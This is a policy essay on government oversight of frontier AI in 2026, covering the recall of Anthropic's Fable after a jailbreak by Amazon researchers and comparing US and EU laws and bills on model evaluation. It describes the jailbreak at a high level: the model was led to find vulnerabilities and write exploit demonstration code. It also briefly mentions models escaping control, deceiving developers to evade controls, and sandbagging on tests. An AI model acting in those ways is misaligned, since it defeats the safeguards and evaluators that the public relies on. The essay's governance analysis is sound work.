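The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the ban. Semafor linked the controls to fears that China could gain access to the model and copy it. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. The administration had approved 111 organisations to receive Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to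 Anthropic said the lab quickly cut off a telecommunications company's access when the government asked.

No test of Fable's safeguards could have settled a dispute about who should have Mythos. Trump had also just put the NSA's Director in charge of determining which models were covered, and the agency was reportedly already lobbying for a particular restriction on one developer. A finding from the NSA that Fable was dangerous would therefore have been harder to trust than the same finding from CAISI.

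### What the jailbreak showed

The fullest public account of the bypass comes from Anthropic, the company with the most to lose from it. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon's researchers prompted Fable to identify a number of software vulnerabilities, and that in one case the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, including eight it named, could write the same demonstration.

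Anthropic obviously wanted this result, but because it named the models, anybody with Amazon's report could check the comparison. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's invitation. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions ordinary defenders would ask, and that the government's response seemed far out of line with what they found. Other security experts wrote to the administration that rival models had the same weakness.

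The administration insisted that the bypass unlocked dangerous abilities. One official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not pass the bar that Mythos had set. This argument has merit, because a weakness shared by two models' safeguards matters more in the model with more dangerous abilities. But it works only if the bypass could reach those abilities, and Anthropic reported that it had exposed none that were unique to Mythos. A government tester could have checked this, but if one did, the result has not been made public.

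Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have since begun to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It has four criteria: how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two. It might score higher on the other two, since Anthropic had described it as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws.

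An evaluator could measure much of this, but could not determine what score justifies taking a product away from hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic noted that governments had no agreed standard for when to act. It complained that officials had recalled Fable over one narrow bypass, a test it thought every frontier model would fail. According to press accounts relayed by Herrera and Nolan, officials demanded guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many security experts think is currently impossible. If that was the standard, it was a choice about acceptable risk that a technical finding could not have settled.

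### How the controls came off

The evaluators seem to have had more influence over the models' return. The US official told Axios that Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had already dealt with the problem. CAISI and the NSA replied that the changes weren't good enough, and the company made more. The heads of various agencies then gradually approved them. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

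If the official is right, a negative finding from two evaluators kept the models off the market until the company had satisfied them, though no rule required Lutnick to wait. That account seems to conflict with Transformer's view that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on events. Each account may describe a different stage. Transformer lists seven officials who, according to Politico, weighed in when the White House first responded, and none came from CAISI. The centre's head, Chris Fall, held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday, when the models were already offline.

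The evidence for the later influence is thin, however. It comes from one official, who had a reason to present the affair as a technical process. Transformer reported that Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, were meanwhile pressing the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Technical approval and political pressure both favored restoring access, so it is unclear which Lutnick followed. A better test of CAISI's influence would be a case in which it objected but the president's advisers still wanted access restored.

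Anthropic's main fix was a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests to the larger one. It blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also reported that CAISI had tested the safeguards before and after the change and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

If CAISI already thought the old safeguards extraordinarily strong on 12 June, Lutnick departed from its finding when he blocked Fable. If it tested them only afterwards, he may have had no CAISI finding to depart from. CAISI may also have thought the safeguards extraordinarily strong as a whole but still wanted Anthropic to close one hole in them, which would reconcile the company's account with the official's. A short published report would clear this up, but in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, so the public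 has only Anthropic's summary of CAISI's opinion.

Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Gokkoyun's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026). The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that his letter withdrawing the controls, which Reuters saw, listed Anthropic's promises to detect and address security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. A government can reasonably ask for promises about future conduct, but they don't explain why a model that was too dangerous on 12 June was safe enough on 30 June.

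### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day some US organisations got Mythos 5 back, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners. The company said this was at the US government's request and that it had told the government who the partners were. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes this notice and a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who called the limit "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. The Straits Times reported that, in another post, Altman accepted that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but objected to the government "picking the customers".

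At the start of July the model was still on hold, and a source told Axios that OpenAI was in daily technical discussions about its release. The wait had lasted 12 days when Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress.

More of the public evidence about GPT-5.6 comes from outside evaluators than from the US government. METR published its findings on Sol, but they concerned the model's ability to do AI research, while the executive order is about hacking. UK AISI found vulnerabilities that OpenAI listed in the model's documentation. Transformer reported that the documentation listed none from CAISI, and that the centre was only peripherally involved in both the delay and the approval. The phrase "daily technical discussions" suggests that someone in the government was examining the model or its safeguards, but the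 published accounts don't identify the testers or give their results.

It is also unclear who decided. Formally, OpenAI did, because it limited its own launch. The notice attributes the request to the government as a whole, and OpenAI gives no reason for it in the passage that Center for American Progress quotes. The delay may have been useful if government testers found a flaw and OpenAI fixed it, but it may equally have made customers wait 12 days for no benefit.

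Informality also made the decision harder to challenge. Anthropic could have challenged the letter it received in court. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" because it relied on powers that were never designed for publicly accessible AI systems. OpenAI had only a request, which it had accepted. A judge would have had little evidence of whether officials had followed their evaluators.

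### Licensing or cooperation

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps together amount to a licensing system, even though no single one does. The government decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. The think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. It objects to a president exercising this power alone and in secret. A president could, for instance, let one political party use a new model before an election as a "trusted partner" and refuse the other.

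It also suggests that OpenAI may have complied because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. The dates make this inference about motive plausible, and a person familiar with the events told Axios that companies would not dare to defy the White House. Ropes & Gray had warned in June that the voluntary scheme could become one that companies felt they had to follow. Anthropic itself wanted officials to be able to block unsafe models, but under a statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

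The administration has a serious case too. In the order, Trump attributed American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to burden the industry with regulation, and he presented close work with companies as the way to get secure technology into use quickly. Fable was back within three weeks and GPT-5.6 was cleared in less than two, which a formal licensing procedure with hearings and appeals would struggle to match. Speed also mattered on 12 June because Fable was already in public use. If the bypass had been as dangerous as officials feared, attackers could have kept using it during a month of proceedings.

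The case for cooperation is that it gives the government more information. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of Trump's AI task force, wants talks with companies to be "candid and comprehensive" so that the government stays informed without holding developers back, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*. Developers know things about their models that a government tester with a few weeks' access may never find. They will probably admit a weakness more readily in private than at a public hearing in front of competitors.

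Some secrecy is easy to defend. Trump gave no reason in the order for classifying the benchmarks, but developers could train their models to do well, or deliberately badly, on tests they had seen. Publishing a description of an unfixed bypass would help attackers. One official told Axios that models at or above the level of Mythos should go through the administration so it could make sure the government's national security apparatus was hardened enough. For that purpose, the government needs an accurate finding about what a model can do and time to act on it, but it does not need to publish the finding first.

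These arguments support acting before explaining much better than they support never explaining. By 1 July, Anthropic had closed the bypass and publicly described it, so the government could have stated who tested Fable, what they found and whether CAISI and the NSA agreed, without telling attackers anything useful. It could have done the same for GPT-5.6 after 8 July, leaving out whatever was still sensitive. The case for cooperation also depends on a company being able to refuse, but in June the government responded to what it saw as Anthropic's refusal with an order that took the company's best models off the market.

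It is less clear whether "licensing" is the right word. A licensing system covers everyone who wants to sell a product, but the evidence from June and July concerns only two companies. The official quoted above wanted every model at or above Mythos's level to go through the administration, which would be a licensing system if the government enforced it. Whether the government enforces it depends partly on the terms of a framework that the public has not seen.

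### From August to December

Trump ordered the August framework in June, and it was still unpublished when CBS News reported on it in September. Several senators wrote to the administration asking for information about it, according to the Center for American Progress. The officials who wrote the framework may have filled the gaps in the order, for example by letting a developer contest a determination or by requiring CAISI's view in writing, but outsiders cannot find out whether they did.

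The halt to CAISI's reports has a similar effect, though the centre still publishes reports on Chinese models, whose release the US government cannot prevent. The missing reports seem to be mainly on American models, for which readers could have compared the findings with what officials then did. In May, according to Transformer, the Commerce Department had already removed, without explanation, a section of its website about the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

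In the autumn, the White House's request to developers also held up UK AISI, the other government evaluator that regularly tests American models. UK AISI lost 17 days of access. The US government may reasonably want its own agencies to see the most capable American models first. But if UK AISI has to wait, its findings are more likely to arrive after US officials have decided, and those officials lose a free second opinion.

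The administration has meanwhile moved towards auditors that developers hire themselves. In late September, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments that Trump called "morally binding". On 4 October he set up the Super Intelligence Force, the task force that Clayton leads, and gave it 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to report. The report is to cover topics including standards for advanced models, civil liberties and the possible costs of too much regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

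The Force's reported charter also raises the question of whether AI companies should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass their safeguards. Such a duty could have changed the events of June. Amazon had told Anthropic about the Fable jailbreak, so Anthropic would have had to report it to a designated office, and evaluators might have examined it before Jassy mentioned it on a call about something else. Democratic Representative Lori Trahan objected that the Force lacked a lasting strategy authorized by Congress. Bills now in Congress would put parts of the system into law.

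On 3 December, members of the Force met representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI's models, to set dates for carrying out the Accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026. By the same date, they are to announce a process for controls that stop models from getting into digital systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, they are to put minimum internal standards for those controls in place and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance.

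On this timetable, the auditors may start work a month before there are any standards for them to check. The milestones CNA lists do not include publishing the auditors' findings, sending them to CAISI or the NSA, or delaying a release when an auditor objects. An auditor at Anthropic in June could have examined Amazon's report within days and told the board how serious the bypass was, but Lutnick could still have sent his letter without reading the auditor's assessment.

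## How laws and bills connect findings to decisions

A finding that a model is dangerous can stop a release only if a law lets an official act on that finding. The US had no such law in June 2026, when the government blocked Fable. The EU included such a provision in its AI Act in 2024, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. In the US, members of Congress and two leading developers have proposed several similar provisions.

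These laws and bills vary widely in how much power they give officials over developers, but most do not bind officials to the evaluators' findings at all.

None of the American proposals is law. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026) and take control in January. Bills that have not passed by then will lapse and have to be reintroduced. President Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), and he could veto whatever passes. The next Congress will probably start from these drafts, so their details still matter.

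### Warnings that officials may ignore

Under Article 90 of the EU AI Act, the scientific panel may send the AI Office a qualified alert if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the Act's "systemic risk" category, whose developers have the heaviest duties. The panel must describe the facts and give its reasons, but it does not have to prove its suspicion, which makes sense for outside experts who may never have tested the model.

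An alert allows the Commission to act but does not oblige it to. Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate the model after consulting a board of member states' representatives, and the Commission may appoint independent experts, including members of the panel, to do the testing. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code. Under Article 93, it may then request that the developer reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses such a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

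Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission may request measures to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Restricting or recalling a model is a harsher step, but the Commission need only consider it necessary and appropriate. In principle, then, the Commission could pull a model from the market without having tested it. It would have to state its grounds, normally after hearing the developer, and the developer could challenge the measure in the EU's courts.

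The Act itself sets no deadline for the Commission to act on an alert and does not require it to explain a decision not to act. It leaves the detailed procedure for alerts to Implementing Regulation 2025/454. Developers do not need approval before releasing a model, so the model can stay on sale while the Commission decides.

Letting the Commission ignore its own experts is open to objection, but the panel needs only a suspicion to issue an alert. If every alert forced the AI Office to run a full evaluation, the panel would control the Office's workload, and a weak alert could take testers away from a more dangerous model. The Commission can also open an evaluation without an alert.

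The main American bill would use private evaluators instead of the panel. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in the U.S. House on 23 July 2026. It would require a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to retain a licensed IVO. At least every six months, the IVO would report to the developer and to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at the same time.

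The IVO would judge whether the developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. An IVO would therefore have to weigh Heron's benefits against its dangers, and the bill would make that judgement part of a technical report.

A bad report alone does not threaten a release. The IVO must notify the Commerce Secretary only if it determines that a model falls short in a way that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", and it must do so within 72 hours. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, carrying out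 a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

The FRONTIER Act does not require the Secretary to act on such a referral, answer it or record a reason for not acting. If an IVO refers Heron, the Secretary could read the report, decide that the developer's filters will hold, and let the release go ahead without writing anything. The bill's provisions on judicial review cover only orders against a developer, so a court could not use them to review the Secretary's decision.

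The developer has to write more than the Secretary does. Within 14 days of a report, it must describe what it has done or will do about the IVO's recommendations. The IVO then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether those steps are enough, which the developer must send to the Under Secretary. The model can stay on the market even if the opinion is negative.

### What it takes to block a model

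The FRONTIER Act requires much more of the Secretary to block a model than to leave one alone. To block a model for longer than a short emergency, the Secretary must find an imminent catastrophic risk and set out the facts and main reasons in writing. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but does not need their agreement. If the Secretary has published relevant testing methods, the finding must come with a technical assessment that applies them. But the bill does not require the Secretary to publish any methods, so a Secretary who has published none could issue an order without a technical assessment and without mentioning what the IVO concluded.

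In an emergency, the Secretary may issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, without warning if the danger is too imminent to allow it. This order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the Secretary must hand over the information behind the order and bears the burden of justifying it. If the developer requests a hearing on the tenth day, the decision might come on the fortieth, leaving the Secretary five days to issue a final order before the provisional one expires. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding.

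These rules would have improved somewhat on the events of June. Unlike Lutnick's letter, as Anthropic described it, an order under the FRONTIER Act would have had to describe the source of the danger "with reasonable particularity", state the criteria for lifting the restrictions and describe any fix that would work. But a court could not review a provisional order until a final one followed, unless the developer challenged the law itself as unconstitutional. A provisional order could have kept Fable offline for as long as the export controls did and then ended before any judge reviewed it, and perhaps before the hearing produced a decision.

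It is also unclear whether Amazon's finding would have met the bill's standard. Anthropic's best argument was that other models could find the same vulnerabilities. The bill covers help with a cyber weapon only if that help "is not publicly available", which favours a developer whose rivals sell the same help. But the bill's exception for public information applies only if people can get the information from something other than a foundation model, so a rival model's ability to answer the same question would not count. A court would have to reconcile the two provisions.

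The bill would make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to stop an official who tried to restrict a model for that reason in any other way. But an official who gave a different reason could argue that the bill did not apply, as Lutnick could have done if he had cited only fears of Chinese access to the model.

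The main criticism of the bill, made in the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*, is that officials would receive a lot of information but could act only on large events. For example, a developer would have to report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody had been hurt, but the Secretary could not suspend the model for that reason alone, because suspension requires a present or impending catastrophe.

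Others doubt that anyone would be in place to run the scheme, a concern raised in *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. The bill provides for the Under Secretary's appointment in a line of its definitions, appropriates no money for the office and gives the appointee 180 days to write three sets of rules. The sponsors' earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have provided $100 million a year for the federal centre that oversees the IVOs, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. Saxena (2026) explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the sponsors split that draft into 11 parts, so the money could still come from another bill.

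The June draft gave no federal agency a veto over releases, so the emergency power was a large step. The risk of abuse is a good reason to keep that power narrow. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who counts the power to shut models down among the provisions that a president who dislikes a particular AI company could most easily abuse.

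Anthropic has had more reason than most companies to worry about such a president, and its proposal would take the decision away from the executive entirely. The company first published a framework in June. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) compares it to the Federal Aviation Administration's testing of aircraft, because the government could block or reverse deployments that fail. By October, Anthropic's representatives were showing legislators a draft bill with a narrower power.

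CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes the draft bill, based on Politico's reporting. Private evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine each developer and its models. The developer could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Evaluators who determined that a model posed an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing their assessment. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model, and no other federal body could suspend it.

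Anthropic's proposed bill has the same limits on casualties and damage as the FRONTIER Act but covers fewer dangers. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) lists a biological weapon, a cyberattack and a model's escape from its developer's control. The reported deadline is also looser. Under the FRONTIER Act, the 72 hours start when the IVO determines that the risk exists. If Anthropic's deadline period starts only when the whole assessment is complete, an evaluator who discovers the danger on the second day of a month-long assessment could wait four weeks for the period to start.

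People who want strict rules were hostile to the draft. thezvi found it unacceptable and suspected that the company feared enforcement against itself more than it wanted enforcement against everyone. Bullock called it "pretty reasonable" but judged it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, mainly because it gives officials almost no power to write rules and less power to shut models down. His remark about a president who dislikes a particular company is also the best defence of limiting both powers. Anthropic's spokesperson said the government would still have the "ability to block or deter dangerous deployments".

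A judge can't be expected to understand attack code any better than a minister, but a judge normally hears both sides and rules on evidence, and a rival company's chief executive cannot settle the matter with a phone call. In June, a judge would probably have asked Lutnick to show that Amazon's bypass gave attackers something new, and he would have needed a finding from CAISI or another evaluator to do so. The draft does not require the department to listen to its evaluators, but officials who had not listened would struggle in court. Going to court takes time, although federal judges can act within hours in an emergency, but only if the government arrives with its evidence ready.

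One bill would allow a shutdown without any evaluator's finding. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, companies would report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, and the department could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that an incident counts only if it happens outside structured testing and involves a system the company offers to others. The July breach of Hugging Face, which helped inspire the bill, began inside an OpenAI test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it.

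### Approval before release

At the start of December, two proposals went further than the FRONTIER Act. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers of advanced models to obtain government approval before each release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside the companies. Both would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) regard them as the strongest federal AI bills so far.

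Schiff would leave the testing to IVOs. He has argued that the companies cannot police themselves because of "too much profit motive, too much of a collective action problem" (quoted in MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*). A developer that pauses to fix a safety problem falls behind one that does not. Requiring every developer to get approval would reduce that disadvantage.

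The main objection to licensing is that it gives the government power over every advanced model, including models that nobody has found dangerous. A slow regulator could delay useful products, and a partisan one could favour its friends. Schiff answers partly that the government already has this power. In August he and four other senators complained to the administration about its "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" to Fable and GPT-5.6, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. They feared that customers who could not rely on American models would turn to Chinese ones, and they wanted a public process written into law. Hashim and colleagues similarly describe MONITOR as formalising what the administration already does.

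This is a reasonable answer on predictability. Whether it also answers the concern about abuse depends on how the regulator must treat an IVO's report. A licence requirement binds the developer, but unless the statute ties approval to the evaluation, the regulator could license a model that the IVO had failed or refuse one that it had passed.

The SAFE AI Act would have officials test models themselves, both before a company used a model internally and before it released one. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep humans meaningfully in charge of AI research. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The draft would give an evaluator some of the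 decision-maker's job, because how fast capabilities may safely grow is largely a question of acceptable risk.

Embedded evaluators could deal with some of the problems METR ran into with Sol and Opus 5.5. They would have more time, and they could watch how a model behaves in the company's own work, where there are fewer signs that it is being tested.

Hashim and colleagues consider timing the draft's biggest problem. The Secretary would get emergency powers almost at once, but most other measures would wait 18 months. If Congress passed the draft in January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028. Khan gives the best reply, though she was writing about a different proposal. She warned that there are no agreed ways yet to measure loss of control, or AI that speeds up its own development, and that developing them will take years. A duty to meet standards that nobody has written would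 protect no one, and 18 months may be too short to write them.

A third bill, the American AI Security Act, would give the evaluator most of the power. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced it on 10 November. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would have to let the NSA examine covered models before release and after substantial modifications. The NSA would look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, which the government could extend by another 30. Developers would then generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model.

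If the NSA told Heron's developer to remove the model's ability to write attack code, the developer would have to comply or keep Heron off the market. MeriTalk mentions no minister who could decide that Heron's value to defenders justified the risk. Gottheimer argues for government testers because outside organisations lack the capacity and security clearances. This is plausible for tests that draw on secret intelligence about weapons, but it is not a reason for the agency that runs the tests to make the final decision as well. An intelligence agency has its own interests in powerful hacking tools and in who gets them, as the NSA's reported lobbying over Fable suggests.

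The Senate has not settled who should test AI models. In September, three senators, including the Republican majority leader, John Thune, were negotiating a bill that would let the government block certain models and let companies challenge the decision in federal court. The dispute was over who would run the safety tests, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, proposed that independent auditors verify that a model meets federal safeguards before it is released, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

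### Evaluations that cannot block

In a blueprint published in June, OpenAI proposed a compulsory CAISI evaluation of each frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could ship the model if CAISI missed its deadline. OpenAI wrote in the same document that decisions about the pace of AI should not be left to any one company, but its proposal would still let each company decide whether to release its own models.

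Khan argued that such a requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with every release. She also noted that CAISI would develop its methods with the companies it tests. In her view, the blueprint's real backstop is legal liability for severe harm, with no blanket protection for developers, but OpenAI stated this only as a principle. If Congress wrote it into law, a developer that released Heron against CAISI's warning could expect the victims' lawyers to cite that warning in court. That might restrain a large company, but not one that expected a catastrophe to bankrupt it anyway.

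There are some reasons not to give evaluators a veto over releases. Without one, CAISI's staff could report what they found without worrying that each sentence might cost a company billions, and developers might show them more. An agency with no accepted test for loss of control also has a weak claim to stop a release on that ground. But these reasons support giving the decision to a different official rather than having no official who can make it.

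The laws of California, New York and Illinois work in much the same way, though CSIS reads only the Illinois law as requiring outside evaluation. Under all three, a bad finding can embarrass a developer or support a penalty for breaking some other duty, but the developer still decides whether to release the model. IAPP considered the June draft in Congress arguably stronger than these state laws, even though it included no federal veto.

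The states may also learn of safety problems late. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the California and New York laws generally require actual harm, such as a death or injury, before an event counts as a "critical safety incident", though they make an exception for a model that deceives its developer to evade controls.

Congress may displace these laws. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new substantive duties on developers concerning transparency, outside audits or incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Trahan lists the California, New York and Illinois statutes as examples of laws the bill targets. Representative Scott Peters, who supports the bill, wanted uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork", according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan introduce bipartisan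 FRONTIER Act, strengthen oversight*. LawAI wanted narrower preemption and stronger federal powers than the June draft offered.

Trahan has since changed her position on state laws. Her 19 November outline would keep those that protect people better than the federal law and override only weaker ones, Broadband Breakfast reports. The new version, which Obernolte has not formally joined, still relies on IVOs and would set no binding federal safety standards. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws, and OpenAI's blueprint would replace state law. Khan's objection to the blueprint applies to any such bill. If Congress overrides state laws before federal evaluators have working methods, there will be a period with neither the state laws nor working federal evaluations.

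### When the evaluator is late

A deadline can determine whether a model is released before anyone has reached a finding. Under OpenAI's blueprint and the American AI Security Act, a developer may release its model if the government does not finish its review in time, whereas under a plain licensing rule the developer must wait until it has a licence.

Suppose that CAISI can complete 12 evaluations a year and that five developers each have four models ready for release each year. If developers can release a model once a deadline passes, even if its evaluation isn't finished, 12 models come out after an evaluation and eight without one. If developers need approval, eight models are still waiting at the end of the first year and 16 at the end of the second. More testers would help in either case, but until Congress pays for them, the law has to either expose the public to unevaluated models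 or make developers wait.

A deadline that favours release could also lead a developer with an alarming model to launch it in a busy month, when the testers are least likely to finish. Evaluators who find something worrying on day 29 must either issue a warning they cannot yet support or give no warning. The extension in Gottheimer's bill helps, though a new test can take longer than 60 days to build.

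Requiring approval without setting a deadline has the opposite fault, because it gives officials a reason to keep asking for more tests. An official who approves a dangerous model will be blamed for it, but few people will notice the benefits they miss while a model awaits approval. An unfriendly government could also stop a company's product by doing nothing, and the company would find it hard to challenge a decision that had not been made.

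As a middle course, a law could let a developer whose evaluation is late release the model to a limited group of customers, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6, and open it to everyone when the evaluation is complete. It could also require the developer to tell customers that the testers had not finished, so that the public does not mistake a model released because time ran out for one that passed its evaluation.

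The FRONTIER Act has no deadline of this kind because a developer can release a new model without waiting for the IVO. It need only publish its own report on the model by the time it deploys it. The bill's deadlines apply to the government's orders, which lapse after 45 or 90 days even if the danger remains. Officials must therefore keep acting to keep a model off the market, but they can leave an IVO's warning unanswered indefinitely. The EU Act also makes release the default.

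### The instruments compared

A law can be strict with developers and still treat evaluators' findings as advice. Almost all the laws and bills here do so. The exception is the American AI Security Act, under which the NSA's recommendations are generally binding until the agency's time runs out. The ratings for MONITOR and SAFE are tentative. Hashim and colleagues describe officials who could block a model, but no rule requiring those officials to follow the evaluators. If the final text of SAFE automatically barred the release of models that failed a safety standard, evaluators' findings on those standards would be binding.

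None of the laws or bills gives an evaluator's warning presumptive weight, the level of deference that best fits what evaluators can and cannot show. Congress could change this with a short amendment to the FRONTIER Act, under which an IVO's referral would suspend a release until the Secretary produced evidence against the referral.

In the table, a dash marks a point that the accounts cited above do not cover.

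| Instrument | Who evaluates | Finding that triggers action | Who decides | If the evaluator is late or silent | Reasons for departing from a finding | Role of courts | Deference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | Scientific panel; AI Office or appointed experts | Suspected concrete risk at EU level | European Commission | Model stays on sale | None required by the Act itself for leaving an alert alone | Can annul a measure or change a fine | Advisory |
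| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Licensed IVO | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Secretary | Model stays on sale | None for ignoring a referral; written finding needed to block | Review final orders | Advisory |
| MONITOR Act | IVO | — | Regulator in the Commerce Department | No release without approval | — | — | Advisory (tentative) |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government staff inside companies | Unacceptable danger | Commerce Secretary | — | — | — | Advisory (tentative) |
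| American AI Security Act | NSA | NSA recommendation | NSA, in effect | Developer may release | — | — | Binding until the deadline |
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI | None can block | Developer | Developer may release | — | Liability after severe harm | Advisory |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Registered private evaluator | Imminent enumerated risk | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | — | — | The court itself decides | Advisory |
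| California, New York and Illinois laws | Outside evaluator in Illinois; optional in the other two | None can block | Developer | — | — | — | Advisory |

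## Who must put disagreement in writing

Most of these laws and bills let an official ignore a warning without explaining why. An explain-or-follow rule would change that, but others may disagree too. If the evaluator flags Heron, the developer may dispute the test, some of the evaluator's staff may think the flag is a mistake, and an analyst in the minister's department may object if the minister decides to release the model anyway. A record of disagreement states in writing who disagrees with a finding, on which point and why. A duty to write one has different benefits and drawbacks for each of these people.

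### The official who departs from a finding

The United States Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national limits on air pollutants such as ozone and must review them every five years. The Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, an independent group of scientists, recommends changes. Under section 307(d)(3) of the Clean Air Act, the EPA must set out or summarise the committee's findings when it proposes a limit. If the proposal "differs in any important respect" from the committee's recommendations, the EPA must explain why. The United States Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit quoted that wording in a 2002 case, and the D.C. Circuit (2013) restated the duty in *Mississippi v. EPA*.

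The EPA can still choose a different limit from the one its scientists want. But it has to explain the difference when it proposes the limit, while people can still object, and a court can later examine the reasons. The duty to explain doesn't produce agreement, and McCarthy (2007) reported in *Air Quality Standards and Sound Science* that the committee had sharply criticised several of the EPA's decisions.

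To work for AI, the rule would also have to cover inaction. The EPA can't avoid the rule by doing nothing, because the law makes it review each limit on a schedule. But a frontier model goes on sale unless an official steps in, so a minister who ignores the warning about Heron may never make a decision that she has to explain.

The EU's rules have this gap. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) gives the AI Office two weeks from receiving a complete qualified alert, which is a warning about a dangerous model, to decide whether to act. If the Office decides not to act, it closes the alert and does not have to give reasons, although it must give reasons when it refuses the panel's request to obtain documents from a developer. A better rule would treat any warning left unanswered after two weeks as a departure and require the official to explain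 it.

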